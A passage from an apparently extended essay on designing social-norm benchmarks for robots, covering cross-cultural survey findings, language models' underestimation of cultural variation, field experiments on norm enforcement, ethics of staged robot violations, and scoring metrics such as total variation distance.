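The differences that did exist followed a pattern. The researchers measured what they call individualistic morality, meaning how far people put care, fairness and liberty ahead of loyalty, authority and purity. Participants considered nine dilemmas, such as whether it is better to cause someone pain or to be disloyal to one's kin. Society scores ran from −1.9 in Ethiopia to 1.3 in Sweden, and each additional point went with a rise of 0.28 in the average appropriateness rating. The implied gap between Ethiopia and Sweden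 is

0.28 × (1.3 + 1.9) ≈ 0.9 points

A benchmark that divides acts into acceptable and unacceptable at zero would give opposite labels to an act with a mean of 0.4 in one society and −0.5 in another, even if both societies rank all 150 scenarios in the same order.

Participants also said whether somebody who disapproved of an act would mainly object that it was vulgar, that it was inconsiderate or that it made no sense. More individualistic societies were especially tolerant of vulgar acts but relatively strict about inconsiderate ones. Blocking a lift door is inconsiderate rather than vulgar, so people in Sweden may be less forgiving of a robot that does it than their general permissiveness suggests. This is only a guess, because all the scenarios were about people.

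### How close a stranger may come

Distance is easier to compare across countries, since people can give it in centimetres. For *Preferred Interpersonal Distances* (2017), Sorokowska, Sorokowski and colleagues questioned 8,943 people in 42 countries in 2013, using a picture that needed almost no translation. A human figure stood at each end of a 220-centimetre scale. Participants imagined being one figure and marked how close the other could come before a conversation became uncomfortable. The researchers recruited people in shopping centres, through advertisements and through personal contacts, and avoided student samples.

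On average, people wanted 135 cm between themselves and a stranger, 92 cm for an acquaintance and 32 cm for someone close to them. These distances differed significantly between countries. With each additional degree in a place's average yearly temperature, the preferred distance from strangers fell by 0.82 cm, so people somewhere 15 degrees warmer would accept a stranger about 12 cm closer. The preferred distance from someone close to them rose by 1.27 cm per degree. Women wanted strangers to stay about 4 cm further away than men did.

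The results also give reason to doubt familiar generalisations. In the 1960s the anthropologist Edward Hall classed Arab countries among the "contact cultures", whose members stand close together. Yet Lifehacker's summary of the study lists Saudi Arabia among the countries where people want the most space, along with Romania, Hungary, Turkey and Uganda. The Romanian sample had only 56 people, 48 of them women, so Romania's exact position in the ranking is uncertain.

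A designer shouldn't program these distances into a robot. Participants were thinking of a conversation with a person, whereas a delivery robot mostly passes people or stands beside them. Nobody can keep 135 cm from a stranger in a full lift. Sorokowska and colleagues also relied on participants' stated preferences and didn't observe how close participants actually stood to others. The picture task is worth copying, with a drawing of the robot in place of figure B.

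### The same people, asked about two cultures

With the Krupka-Weber method, which pays people to predict one another's ratings, researchers can ask one person about two different norms. Krupka, Weber and colleagues (2022) tried this in *When in Rome* with 155 students at an American business school, 109 born in the United States and 46 in 18 other countries. The students rated seven possible tips on a $10 lunch, from nothing to 20%. In one round they had to match the ratings of another student at the university, in another those of a student born in the same country, and finally they gave their personal view. They then did the same for seven arrival times at a meeting in the library.

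When trying to match the ratings of fellow students, students born abroad gave their highest rating to a tip of 16.6% on average, almost the same as American-born students (16.7%), so they knew the local norm. When trying to match compatriots instead, the 42 from countries where guidebooks recommend lower tips than in America gave their highest rating to a tip about 3 percentage points lower than when matching fellow students. The same people gave different answers about different groups, as they should if the method measures a group's norm.

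However, the change was smaller than the 8.5-point difference between the guidebooks' recommended tips, which average about 3.5% for these 42 students' countries of birth and 12% for the United States. One reason may be that the analysis used the tip that people rated most appropriate, not the smallest acceptable one. In a country where nobody expects a tip, leaving nothing is fine, but 15% may still seem generous. Students who had lived in the United States for years may also have become less familiar with the norm in their country of birth.

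The results for punctuality were much weaker. Students' guesses about their compatriots had a correlation of 0.15 with the published descriptions of national norms, compared with 0.40 for tipping, and most of the comparisons were not statistically significant. The experiment included 15 students from China, five from Singapore and one each from many other countries, which was too few to measure any single foreign norm well. The experiment gives stronger evidence that instructions should name the group to match than that the method works equally well for every kind of norm.

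### How well language models know the differences

Surveying 90 societies is a lot of work, so designers may want to ask a language model instead. Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026) tested this in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*. They asked four models, five times each, to estimate the average rating of each scenario in each society, and compared the estimates with the Global Study's survey results.

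They used one measure for the size of the differences between societies and another for their pattern. To see why both are necessary, suppose that people in four countries rate a robot's boarding a nearly full lift, and that three models estimate the national averages (these figures are invented):

| | Country A | Country B | Country C | Country D | Size ratio | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
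| Survey | −1.2 | −0.4 | 0.4 | 1.2 | – | – |
| Model 1 | −0.6 | −0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Model 2 | 0.4 | −1.2 | 1.2 | −0.4 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Model 3 | −0.6 | 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

The size ratio is the standard deviation of a model's four estimates divided by the standard deviation of the four survey averages. Model 1 puts the countries in the right order but makes them half as different as they are. Model 2 gets the overall amount of variation exactly right but has no idea which countries are the strict ones. Model 3 makes both mistakes, and the real models were most like Model 3:

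| Model | Size ratio | Average correlation across societies |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.27 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.43 | 0.24 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.47 | 0.23 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.47 | 0.33 |

The models therefore estimated the differences between societies at less than half their measured size, and were often wrong about which societies were stricter. Chance variation in the survey explains little of this. After correcting for it, the ratios of estimated to measured differences were still only 0.47 to 0.54. Correcting for inconsistency in the models' answers as well raised the correlations to between 0.26 and 0.40.

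The same models did well within each society, where their estimates for the 150 scenarios had an average correlation of 0.83 to 0.87 with the survey. They correctly estimated that people almost everywhere approve of talking at a party and disapprove of shouting at a funeral. A benchmark that pooled all the scenarios and societies into one correlation would mostly measure how well a model predicts these shared norms, so a model could score well even if it predicted cultural differences poorly. Designers should instead calculate the correlation across societies separately for each scenario, then average the results.

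Accuracy depended heavily on the behaviour. For GPT-5 the correlation averaged 0.62 for kissing and 0.58 for flirting, but 0.11 for reading a newspaper and 0.07 for talking. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people write more about cultural differences in vulgar behaviour, so training data covers those differences better. If so, a robot's ordinary conduct in a corridor is probably among the behaviours whose norms models predict least accurately.

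Asking the models in the local language helped modestly. In a test with 16 societies and 30 scenarios, it raised the average correlation by 0.04 to 0.12 and removed 22% to 69% of the shortfall in size, depending on the model. But the extra variation was not always in the right direction. Algeria and Saudi Arabia allow a clean comparison because people in both had answered the same Arabic questionnaire. None of the models reproduced the difference between them in either English or Arabic. When the prompt named no society, three of the models' estimates were closest to the ones they gave for the United States, and Claude Opus 4.6's were closest to the ones it gave for Australia.

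Part of the error may lie in the survey, whose samples don't represent whole societies. But when the team asked GPT-5 specifically about university students and compared its answers with the students' ratings, the correlation was 0.30, hardly better than before. Stronger models released since then may do better, but for now it would be unwise to let a model write the labels for countries where nobody has run a survey. The simulated householders in the RobotValues benchmark, whose descriptions began with facts such as their country, probably differ less from one another than real householders do.

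### Benchmarks that build culture in

*NormAd* (2024) uses short written stories to test whether a model can judge etiquette from 75 countries. A language model wrote the stories from entries in the Cultural Atlas, an online guide to national customs, and in each story somebody follows or breaks a custom. The model being tested also receives the name of the country, the country with a general value, or a rule of thumb that states the custom. Comparing these conditions helps to show whether a model fails because it lacks information about a custom or because it can't apply it. The correct answers come from the guide, not from a survey, so they don't show how many people in the country agree with a custom, or whether they still do.

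*VideoNorms* (Varimalla, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses 15-second clips from four American and four Chinese television shows, including *The Office* and *iPartment*. Annotators first tried writing down the norms from scratch, but this took too long and produced too many different answers. The researchers then had Gemini 2.0 Pro propose a norm for each clip, label whether the characters followed or broke it, and list the evidence in their words and gestures. Three trained annotators who had grown up in the culture shown corrected every field.

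Annotators corrected 42% to 53% of the fields in the proposals for the Chinese shows, compared with 18% to 26% for the American ones. All three annotators gave the same final answer for 54.0% of the American items but only 14.2% of the Chinese items. This gap may come from the corrections rather than from more disagreement about manners among Chinese annotators. Agreement required the same context, norm and verdict, among other things, and three people who each correct a bad proposal will rarely correct it in the same way. When they did agree on the norm, they usually agreed on whether the characters had followed it.

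For the scored benchmark, Varimalla and colleagues kept the unanimous items. Where the first three people had split two to one, the researchers asked two more and accepted an answer if four of the five agreed. This left 273 American and 269 Chinese items. Only about 71 Chinese items had been unanimous, so roughly 200 of the Chinese labels must depend on the second round, whereas almost all the American labels could come from unanimous items.

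The Chinese half is also easier to guess. Characters follow the norm in 82.9% of its items and 63.7% of the American ones, so a model that always answered "follows the norm" would score those percentages without watching anything. Because each half comes from different shows, *VideoNorms* can test whether a model understands American scenes and Chinese scenes, but not how the two countries would judge the same act. Comparing their judgments would require people in both countries to watch the same clips, preferably filmed for the purpose with a robot in them.

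### Which culture's norm a robot should meet

A benchmark with only American annotators, such as EgoNormia, applies American norms everywhere by default. Yet few people would argue that a robot built in California should follow Californian manners when it shares a lift in a Tokyo hotel with a Brazilian guest and two Japanese guests.

The first serious candidate is the norm of the place. Its advantage is that everyone can learn the same rule, and visitors often do. For example, the foreign-born students in Krupka and colleagues' experiment predicted the local tipping norm almost exactly. Measuring the norm of a place requires surveying its regular users, and in a hotel or airport, many of them may be foreign.

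One could argue instead that a robot should follow its user's norms, above all in a private home. Chinese respondents to the household-robot survey, unlike Americans, slightly preferred that a robot knock before entering the bathroom in an emergency. A Chinese family in Chicago should be able to have the robot knock. The designer then has to ask the family, because country of birth is a weak guide to what one person wants. For example, the foreign-born students' own preferred tip was 15.6%, closer to the norm of their university than to the one they attributed to their compatriots.

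A third view is that the norms of whoever is present should count, because those are the people the robot might offend. This requires separate ratings from each group that show how bad it considers each act. Suppose local guests rate the robot's standing close at 0.5 and foreign guests rate it at −0.8, while both groups rate waiting by the door at 0.2. The robot should wait by the door, although the locals slightly prefer it to stand close. But the robot would have to know who is in the lift, and guessing people's culture from their faces or clothes would be unreliable and insulting.

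Most robots should probably follow local norms in public and the household's wishes at home, and choose an act that every group accepts whenever there is one. The dispute may also affect fewer scenes than one would expect, because the 90 societies were so similar. To find out, a designer can survey two or three groups about the same scenes and count those that receive opposite labels. It would be worth asking locals and visitors which norm the robot should follow in those scenes, a question that none of these surveys included.

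### How long a label stays correct

Gelfand and colleagues' survey and the Global Study share 120 scenarios, so we can see how norms changed over roughly twenty years. The main analysis covered 22 societies. These are some of the average changes, on the scale from −2.5 to 2.5:

| Behaviour | Change in average rating | Societies where ratings rose |
|---|---|---|
| Crying | +0.56 | 100% |
| Listening to music on headphones | +0.48 | 96% |
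| Eating | +0.28 | 86% |
| Talking | −0.02 | 46% |
| Arguing | −0.31 | 14% |
| Flirting | −0.34 | 18% |

Norms became slightly more permissive overall, by about 0.03 points, but people became stricter about arguing and flirting. The changes were small and mostly went in the same direction everywhere. The two surveys had different respondents, so some of the change could come from differences between the samples, though the analysis adjusted for age and gender.

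A label goes out of date when the average rating crosses the line between acceptable and unacceptable. If the rating changes at a steady rate, the time this takes is

years until the label changes = distance from the line / change per year

Ratings of crying rose by about 0.028 points a year. At that rate, a scenario with an average rating of −0.3 would become acceptable in about 11 years, while one at −2 would take more than 70. Ratings of talking changed so slowly that most labels would stay the same for centuries after the robot was retired.

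Norms don't always change at a steady rate, and two surveys can't show whether they did. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the distance people preferred to keep from one another grew by about half worldwide. Labels for how close a robot may come to people could have gone out of date within weeks. New technology can also change norms quickly, and the rise for headphones is probably an example. Judgments of robots may be even less stable, because most people who make these judgments today have never lived or worked with a robot.

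Asking a language model is not a reliable way to find out whether a norm has changed. Eriksson and colleagues had the four models estimate ratings for the present and for twenty years earlier. Once the headphone scenarios were left out, the changes estimated by three of the models showed no correlation with the measured changes, while those estimated by Gemini 3.1 Pro had a correlation of 0.35.

Small changes are hard to detect in a survey too. Suppose 54 people rate a scenario now and another 54 rate it in a few years, and individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The margin of error for the change is then

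1.96 × 1.5 × √(2/54) ≈ 0.57

Ratings of a single scenario in one society could miss even the twenty-year change for crying. If separate groups rated ten similar scenarios, averaging the ratings would reduce the margin of error to about 0.18. Designers should therefore date every label and repeat a fixed set of related scenes each year, including those closest to the line. They should repeat the whole survey after a shock such as a pandemic.

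## What people say is wrong and what they enforce

Even an up-to-date label depends on what people say in a survey, which can differ from what they do and from what they object to in practice. A rider who calls it inappropriate for the robot to squeeze into a nearly full lift may squeeze in themselves on a busy morning and say nothing when the robot does. Written rules can also differ from the ones people apply. A notice by the door may set a limit of eight passengers that everyone in the building ignores.

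In Krupka and Weber's standard dictator game, most raters called an equal split very appropriate, but few players chose it. Researchers have also deliberately broken norms in public to see whether people object.

### Staged violations in the Athens metro

Balafoutas and Nikiforakis (2012), in *Norm enforcement in the city*, describe 300 violations that they and their assistants staged at Syntagma, the main metro station in Athens. The two lines that cross there carry about 650,000 passengers a day. Anyone who objected would therefore probably never meet the violator again and had little to gain from improving their manners. The team broke two norms, 150 times each:

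- *Standing on the right of the escalator.* The violator walked up the left side, stopped beside another passenger and blocked the way for about eight seconds. If the person behind asked them to move, they ignored the first request. The researchers counted this as enforcement only if the person insisted.
- *Not littering.* The violator waited for a single person to approach, walked ahead of them and dropped a piece of paper or a plastic bottle three or four metres in front of them. A reprimand or a request to pick it up counted as enforcement.

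A second team member watched from a distance and recorded the reaction. The researchers also described one of the two violations to each of 150 passengers waiting on the platforms and asked how they would respond.

| | Blocking the escalator | Littering |
|---|---|---|
| Would be bothered "quite a lot" or "a lot" | 45% | 91% |
| Say they would enforce the norm | 29.3% | 18.7% |
| Enforced it when it happened | 19.3% | 4.0% |
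| Believe that most or all passengers know the norm | 33.3% | 89.3% |

Overall, people enforced the norm in 35 of 300 cases (11.7%). In a laboratory game that other researchers had run in Athens, 88.6% of participants paid to reduce another player's earnings.

The share of people who said they would step in over littering was nearly five times the share who did. The gap of ten percentage points for the escalator could be due to chance in samples of this size. Eight more people asked the violator to move but gave up when ignored.

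Littering bothered twice as many people as blocking the escalator, yet passengers enforced the escalator norm almost five times as often. Impatience explains only a little of this difference, since just 5 of the 23 enforcers who gave reasons said they acted only because they were in a hurry. A benchmark designer who measured how strongly people hold a norm by how often they react to violations would conclude that Athenians care more about blocking the escalator than about littering.

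Balafoutas and Nikiforakis suggest that people see the two violators differently. Someone who stands on the left may be a visitor who doesn't know the custom. Everyone knows not to litter, so someone who does it openly probably doesn't care what others think and may turn nasty when challenged.

### Worse violations don't bring more reprimands

People almost everywhere say that worse behaviour deserves a stronger response. Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues (2021), in *Perceptions of the appropriate response to norm violation in 57 societies*, had 22,863 people rate ten scenarios, such as somebody listening to music on headphones at a funeral. Participants also rated four responses: doing nothing, making an angry remark, avoiding the person in future and talking about them to somebody else. The less appropriate people in a country found a behaviour, the more appropriate they found an angry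 remark, with an average correlation of −0.77 between the two ratings.

*Altruistic punishment does not increase with the severity of norm violations* (Balafoutas, Nikiforakis and Rockenbach, 2016) compared reactions to a small and a large act of littering at Cologne's two largest railway stations. A woman threw either an empty coffee cup or a large paper bag of rubbish onto the platform near a passenger standing alone. People surveyed at the stations judged the bag worse and thought it deserved a stronger reprimand. But 14.9% of passengers reprimanded the woman for the cup and 14.4% for the bag. Coders who didn't know the purpose of the study found the reprimands about equally harsh.

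With 202 passengers in each group, the margin of error for the difference is about seven percentage points. The experiment therefore rules out the doubling with severity that the team expected from laboratory results, but not a modest increase.

In half of the trials, the woman dropped some books a few seconds after littering. Passengers helped her pick them up in 13.0% of cases after the cup and 11.8% after the bag. *Direct and indirect punishment among strangers in the field* (Balafoutas, Nikiforakis and Rockenbach, 2014) reports an earlier experiment at the same location, in which 42.9% of passengers helped when nobody had littered. Littering therefore reduced the share of passengers who helped by about 30 percentage points, but only 9% reprimanded the woman in these trials, so an observer who recorded only what people said would have missed most of the response.

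The cup alone was enough to make people withhold help. In a later survey, 90% of those who said they would refuse to help at least one of the two violators said they would refuse both.

### Head-shaking, gossip and avoidance

Berger and Hevenstone (2016), in *Norm enforcement in the city revisited*, repeated the littering experiment in Bern, Zurich and New York. As passengers left a tram or subway train, a researcher threw an empty bottle near a bin instead of into it. Fradera (2016), in *Researchers chucked litter on the streets of New York and Bern*, gives the main figures. In Bern, nearly half of the violations drew some response. People shook their heads or muttered in about a quarter of cases, tidied up the bottle in 13% and directly challenged the violator in 10%. In New York, only a third of violations drew any response, and 4% drew a direct challenge. People in Zurich challenged the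 violator about as often as people in Bern, but tidied up in 26% of cases.

When the researchers put refuse bags around the bin beforehand, direct challenges fell from nearly 8% to less than 3%, and the share of cases in which somebody tidied up fell from 16% to just over 1%. The norm against littering had presumably not changed between trials, but people were less willing to enforce it where others seemed to have given up. Enforcement also depends on who sees the violation. *Social norm enforcement in ethnically diverse communities* (Winter and Zhang, 2018) found that in multi-ethnic German neighbourhoods, members of the majority population sanctioned violations more actively than members of minorities.

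All of these violations involved strangers. Molho, Tybur and colleagues (2020) wanted to include families, friends and workplaces in *Direct and indirect punishment of norm violations in daily life*. Every evening for two weeks, they sent a short survey to the phones of 257 adults in the Netherlands. Participants said whether anyone had done something wrong to them or to somebody else that day, and how they had responded. They reported about 1,500 violations (the paper gives both 1,507 and 1,468). In 44.1% of cases they told somebody else while the offender was absent, in 35.4% they confronted the offender, and in 34.8% they avoided the offender. Some people did more than one of these.

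The confrontation rate is much higher than in Athens, for several likely reasons. Participants often knew the offender, and about 60% of the violations had affected the participants themselves. People confronted offenders more often when they were the victim, valued the relationship or had more power than the offender. Participants also reported on their own conduct, and answering the same questions every evening may have made them more willing to step in.

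The diary results on severity match those of the Cologne experiment. The more wrong participants considered an act, the more likely they were to gossip about the offender or avoid them, and the less likely they were to confront them. People may therefore be less likely to confront a robot about its worst behaviour than about minor violations, and more likely to discuss it with others.

### Lost wallets and survey answers

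Surveys do better at predicting some kinds of conduct than others. *Civic honesty around the globe* (Cohn, Maréchal and colleagues, 2019) describes one of the largest tests of everyday honesty. Research assistants handed in more than 17,000 wallets in 355 cities across 40 countries. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *People Are Surprisingly Honest About Returning Lost Wallets*, an assistant walked into a bank, museum, hotel or similar place, told an employee that they had found the wallet on the street, and left in a hurry. The researchers then waited to see whether the employee contacted the owner.

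On average, employees reported 40% of the wallets without money and 51% of those with money, according to Scientific American. In three countries the team also tried a larger sum, $94.14, and the rate rose to 72%. Both ordinary people and professional economists had expected employees to be less likely to return a wallet with more money in it. Alain Cohn, quoted by the University of Zurich, thinks this is because people mistakenly assume that others are selfish.

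Surveys appear to be much better at identifying which countries are more honest. Tannenbaum, Cohn and colleagues, in *What Do Cross-Country Surveys Tell Us About Social Capital?*, compared the return rates with existing survey measures. Return rates were much higher in countries where people reported more trust in others, or moral concern beyond their own circle.

So people's answers helped to rank countries but gave the wrong direction for the effect of money. In Athens, passengers correctly indicated that they would enforce the escalator norm more often than the littering norm, but overstated both rates. Similarly, in the Swiss naturalisation votes, the best survey design reproduced the effects of applicants' characteristics but not the overall rejection rate. A designer shouldn't assume that a survey that gets rankings, effects or overall rates right will get the others right.

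The wallet experiment is a good reason not to replace observation with questions such as "What would most passengers do if the robot blocked the door?" It doesn't show that surveys measure norms badly, because the people who misjudged the wallets were predicting conduct and might all have agreed that one ought to return a wallet. The experiment also didn't test what passers-by do with a wallet they find themselves.

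### Why most people say nothing

People may mind when the robot squeezes in even if nobody objects. In Athens, people rarely objected to littering, but it bothered most of them, and the team saw no littering other than its own in the four days of the experiment. Passengers also seemed committed to the escalator norm, since 91% of the observers who didn't enforce it walked up the left side as soon as the violator had moved. Rare enforcement is evidence of a weak norm only if people also say that the act doesn't bother them, or often do it themselves.

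Fear is a better explanation for strangers in a station. Among the Athens respondents who would be bothered but wouldn't act, 61% said they feared retaliation. In Cologne the figure was 54% for the cup and 67% for the bag, which may be why the larger violation drew no more reprimands. These are people's own explanations, however, and fear is more respectable to admit than laziness. In Athens, passengers challenged a man 1.90 metres tall in 10 of 100 cases and men 1.70 metres tall in 12 of 100. If fear were the only reason, one might expect a bigger difference, although samples of this size could easily miss a difference of five percentage points.

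Observers may also leave it to someone else to object. The experiments can't show how common this is because the researchers chose situations with one obvious person to object, such as the passenger directly behind the violator on the escalator. When five passengers share a lift with a robot, each can wait for another to speak, so there may be even fewer remarks than in a station corridor.

People may also think the right response to a violation is to do nothing. Researchers call norms about how to enforce other norms metanorms, and Eriksson and colleagues studied them in 57 countries. In 31 countries, participants rated doing nothing as the most appropriate response, and in the other 26 they rated an angry remark highest. Across all the countries, the averages on a scale from 0 to 5 were 2.67 for doing nothing, 2.61 for an angry remark, 2.40 for gossip and 2.02 for avoidance. The samples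 weren't representative. The violations were mostly minor, as are most of those a delivery robot commits. In richer countries, people tended to find gossip more appropriate and physical confrontation less appropriate. People in those countries may therefore say little directly to a robot that offends them.

These explanations have a practical consequence for anyone who observes a robot. A reprimand is good evidence that somebody believes the robot broke a norm, but a few silent passengers are hardly any evidence that it didn't. If 4% of people object to a breach, as with litter in Athens, the chance that ten observers in a row will all stay silent is

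0.96¹⁰ = 0.66

or about two in three.

### When the violator is a robot

In all of these experiments the violator was a person. Niszczota and Antoniou's ultimatum game with language models comes closer to testing sanctions against machines, because rejecting an offer punishes whoever made it. But their participants only rated how appropriate a rejection would be, so the results don't show what people do when a machine is in their way.

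The human experiments give some grounds for guessing how people would respond to a robot that breaks a norm. A delivery robot is unlikely to shout at or hit somebody who criticises it, so fear of retaliation, the most common reason for silence, should matter less. People may also see a robot as ignorant rather than hostile, like the passenger on the wrong side of the escalator, and so correct it more readily. But there is little point in reprimanding a machine that may not understand, so passengers might instead push it aside, refuse to help when it gets stuck, or complain to the company that runs it.

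Complaints are the easiest of these to count, and Chicago's 311 category for delivery robots could supply them. But the number of complaints depends on how many people know where to complain and how many trips the robots make, as well as on how the robots behave. Twenty complaints after 1,000 trips is a hundred times the rate of twenty after 100,000. A complaint can also be about robots being on the pavement at all, so somebody has to read each one before counting it as enforcement of a particular norm.

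### A red light on an empty street

Suppose a delivery robot reaches a pedestrian crossing at two in the morning. The light is red and no vehicle is in sight. In a hypothetical survey of 100 people who live nearby, 75 call crossing on red inappropriate, 80 do it themselves when the street is empty, and 5 would say something to a person who did it. Both the law and the stated norm require the robot to wait, but almost nobody enforces either of them here.

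The argument for crossing is that people's behavior shows which rule they actually follow, and that rule is closer to "don't walk in front of traffic". The written rule is a rough version of it that is easier to teach and enforce. A robot that waits when no traffic is coming delays a parcel without making anyone safer, and may get in the way of pedestrians.

However, this argument treats silence as permission. By the same reasoning, a robot could drop litter in the Athens metro, where 96% of observers said nothing. Relying on objections also gives more influence to people who feel confident enough to speak. Men enforced the norms more than women did in Athens, powerful people confronted offenders more often in the Dutch diary study, and the majority population enforced norms more in the German neighbourhoods. A robot that adjusted its behaviour to the objections it received would follow the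 manners of those groups.

A pedestrian who misjudges the road mostly risks their own life, but a robot that rolls out in front of a car may cause the driver to swerve into somebody else. And if a whole fleet of robots crosses on red every night, residents will see it far more often than they see any one neighbour do it, which could change what they consider normal.

The robot should therefore wait, and a benchmark should generally follow the stated norm when it conflicts with what people enforce. Weak enforcement has too many possible causes to be treated as evidence that people reject the norm.

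Before applying that default, the designer has to check that the conflict is real, because some of the 75 people may have imagined a busy junction in daylight. Suppose the question described this street at this hour, with a robot that can reliably detect cars. If most people then found crossing appropriate, the stated social norm would permit it and only the written rule would forbid it. The operator should still obey that rule, since a company shouldn't decide for itself which traffic laws apply to its machines. But the benchmark should label the law and the social norm separately, because a model could correctly predict that the neighbours wouldn't mind the robot crossing, even though it's illegal.

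What people enforce deserves more weight when it is stricter than what they say in a survey. Suppose riders say the robot may stand by the lift door, but several sigh, squeeze past it and take the stairs the next day. Those reactions take some effort, and the survey may have left out what annoyed them, such as a fan that blows warm air at their legs. The designer should then film the scene and ask again, without assuming that either the answers or the reactions are mistaken.

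### Asking about expected reactions

The easiest way to add enforcement to a benchmark is to extend the survey. *Anger and disgust shape judgments of social sanctions across cultures* has a suitable format. Respondents rate a violation, then rate doing nothing, confrontation, ostracism and gossip on the same six-point scale. For a robot, it makes sense to add moving it by hand and complaining to its operator. The designer should also ask respondents how they would react themselves and how many riders out of a hundred would react in each way. The ratings show which reactions people consider proper, and the other answers are predictions that the designer can check by observing what people do.

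It is safest to treat the predictions as too high until somebody has checked them. For a building that already has a robot, a two-week diary like that of Molho and colleagues is a good intermediate step, because residents report what they did on a particular day. They can also record gossip and avoidance, which an observer in the lift would miss.

A survey raises few ethical problems, since respondents agree to take part and nobody deceives them. The main risk is that someone could identify the people described. A cleaner who admits to kicking the robot could lose their job, so the building's management should never receive individual answers. Diaries also contain information about neighbours and colleagues who haven't consented. Researchers should ask participants to leave out names and delete any that remain.

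### Staging violations with a robot

Observation shows what people do, but it takes many trials. For the lift, the procedure could run as follows:

1. *Choose a mild breach.* The survey should already have found it inappropriate, for example boarding before others have got out. The designer also needs a control in which the robot boards properly.
2. *Randomise.* On each trip, chance decides whether the violator is the robot or a human courier, and whether it breaks the norm.
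3. *Record the reaction.* An observer notes any remark, gesture, push or departure, and how long it took. Przepiorka and Berger (2016), in *The Sanctioning Dilemma*, measured time in this way when a member of their team played music on a phone in a train car.
4. *Give people a chance to withhold help.* A minute later, the robot asks somebody to press the button for its floor. If fewer people help after a breach than after proper behaviour, the difference is an indirect sanction, as it was with the dropped books in Cologne.
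5. *Follow up.* A second researcher asks the passengers why they did or didn't react.

If 4% of people react to a breach, researchers need 74 trials for a 95% chance of seeing at least one reaction. Distinguishing a 10% reaction rate for the courier from a 20% rate for the robot would take about 200 breaches by each. A designer can therefore realistically stage only a few of the benchmark's scenes, and should choose those where the survey and everyday experience seem to disagree.

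Passengers can't consent in advance without spoiling the experiment, so researchers should protect them in other ways. Balafoutas and colleagues had their plans reviewed by the University of Innsbruck, got written permission from the railway company and picked up their litter afterwards. A robot study needs an equivalent review, the building's permission and a person nearby who can stop the robot. The robot shouldn't block an exit, crowd a child or delay someone in a wheelchair, even if those are the breaches researchers most want to understand.

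Staged violations can also put people who object at risk. Balafoutas and Nikiforakis mention a pensioner in Munich whom two teenagers beat severely after he asked them to stop smoking in a metro station. When a robot commits the violation, passengers arguing with one another about it are a greater danger than the robot retaliating. The researchers should end a trial as soon as an argument starts and explain the study to everyone involved.

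Running too many trials could also weaken the norm being measured. People in Bern and New York defended the littering norm less where there was already rubbish around the bin. Similarly, if riders see the robot push in every morning for a month, they may stop objecting.

### Coding reactions in video

Researchers can film a robot's normal work without staging anything. The footage also captures quiet reactions, which in Bern were more than twice as common as direct challenges. Two coders who don't know the survey results can watch each clip and mark whether anyone frowned, stepped back, spoke to the robot, touched it or left.

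The coders also need clips in which the robot behaves properly, because people frown in lifts for many reasons. Suppose they mark a frown or a step back in 30% of the clips where the robot squeezes in and in 18% of the clips where it waits by the door (invented figures again). The breach then accounts for at most about 12 of the 30 percentage points, and for less if the robot tends to squeeze in when the lift is crowded and people are already irritable. Comparing clips with the same number of passengers would reduce this problem.

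Coders should use simple categories. In Cologne, two assistants independently sorted reprimands into low, medium and high intensity from written records of what people had said, and the correlation between their ratings was only 0.52. Judging the intensity of a frown from ceiling-camera video would probably be harder. Video also misses what people do after the elevator doors close, such as complaining to management or deciding to take the stairs the next day.

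The ethical difficulty is the recording. Few respondents in Mathur and colleagues' survey would let a home robot record continuously. A shared lift is less private than a home, but passengers who need to reach the tenth floor can't easily avoid the camera. The building's managers should therefore put up a clear notice, offer another lift without a camera and let people have their clips deleted. Researchers should blur faces once the coders have finished, and shouldn't reuse existing security footage without permission. Publishing the clips in a benchmark requires separate consent from everyone who appears in them. If that is impractical, the designer can publish the coded reactions and film actors in the same scenes.

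## Scoring a model against the measured norm

Once the designer knows from the lift survey what riders think of a robot that boards last and stands close to them, the designer can compare a model's answer with theirs. There are several ways to do this, and they can rank the same models differently.

### Four metrics

The simplest metric is accuracy against one label, the most common answer. A model earns a point for giving that answer and zero for any other. This works well when nearly everyone agrees. In the lift survey, though, only 45 of the 100 riders chose the most common personal view, "somewhat appropriate". A model that answers "somewhat inappropriate", as 30 riders did, scores zero, and so does a model that answers "very inappropriate", as 10 did.

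When people accept several acts, a benchmark can use EgoNormia's overlap score (the number of acts on both the model's list and people's list, divided by the number on either). Suppose riders accept three of the four acts in the lift specification: staying by the door, asking before boarding and waiting for the next lift. A model that lists staying by the door, asking and standing close scores 2/4 = 0.50. A model that accepts all four acts scores 3/4 = 0.75, even though it would let the robot stand close, the one act riders reject. The designer should therefore also report how often a model accepts an unacceptable act.

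When people give ratings on a scale, the model can estimate the average rating for each scene. Mean absolute error is the average distance between these estimates and the actual averages across all scenes. It counts small errors less than large ones, but it can't show whether the model accounts for disagreement among raters.

To test that, the designer can ask the model what percentage of people gave each rating and measure the distance between the two distributions. A common choice is the total variation distance,

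TV = ½ Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

where pᵢ is the share of people who gave rating i and qᵢ is the share the model predicted. It equals the share of people whose answers would have to change for the prediction to be right. The riders' personal views, from "very inappropriate" to "very appropriate", split 10, 30, 45 and 15. If a model predicts 0, 20, 60 and 20, the distance is

½ × (0.10 + 0.10 + 0.15 + 0.05) = 0.20

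Here is how that model (Model 1) compares with two others and with a guess that spreads people equally:

| | Predicted percentages | Most common rating | Error in the mean | Total variation distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0, 20, 60, 20 | Right | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| Model 2 | 0, 0, 100, 0 | Right | 0.23 | 0.55 |
| Model 3 | 40, 5, 5, 50 | Wrong | 0.00 | 0.65 |
| Equal guess | 25, 25, 25, 25 | Tie | 0.10 | 0.25 |

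Model 3 gets the mean exactly right, but it does so by predicting two opposed camps that don't exist. Model 1 has the smallest distance, but it is hardly better than the equal guess. A second random sample of a hundred riders would, by chance, differ from the first by about 0.09 on average. A benchmark should publish this figure and the equal guess's distance, because a distance of 0.20 means little without them.

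Total variation ignores the order of the ratings. If a model moves 20 of 100 riders from "somewhat appropriate" to "very appropriate", the distance is 0.20. The distance is the same if the model moves them to "very inappropriate", which is a much worse mistake. The average number of steps each rider moves along the rating scale differs between the two cases, at 0.20 in the first and 0.40 in the second.

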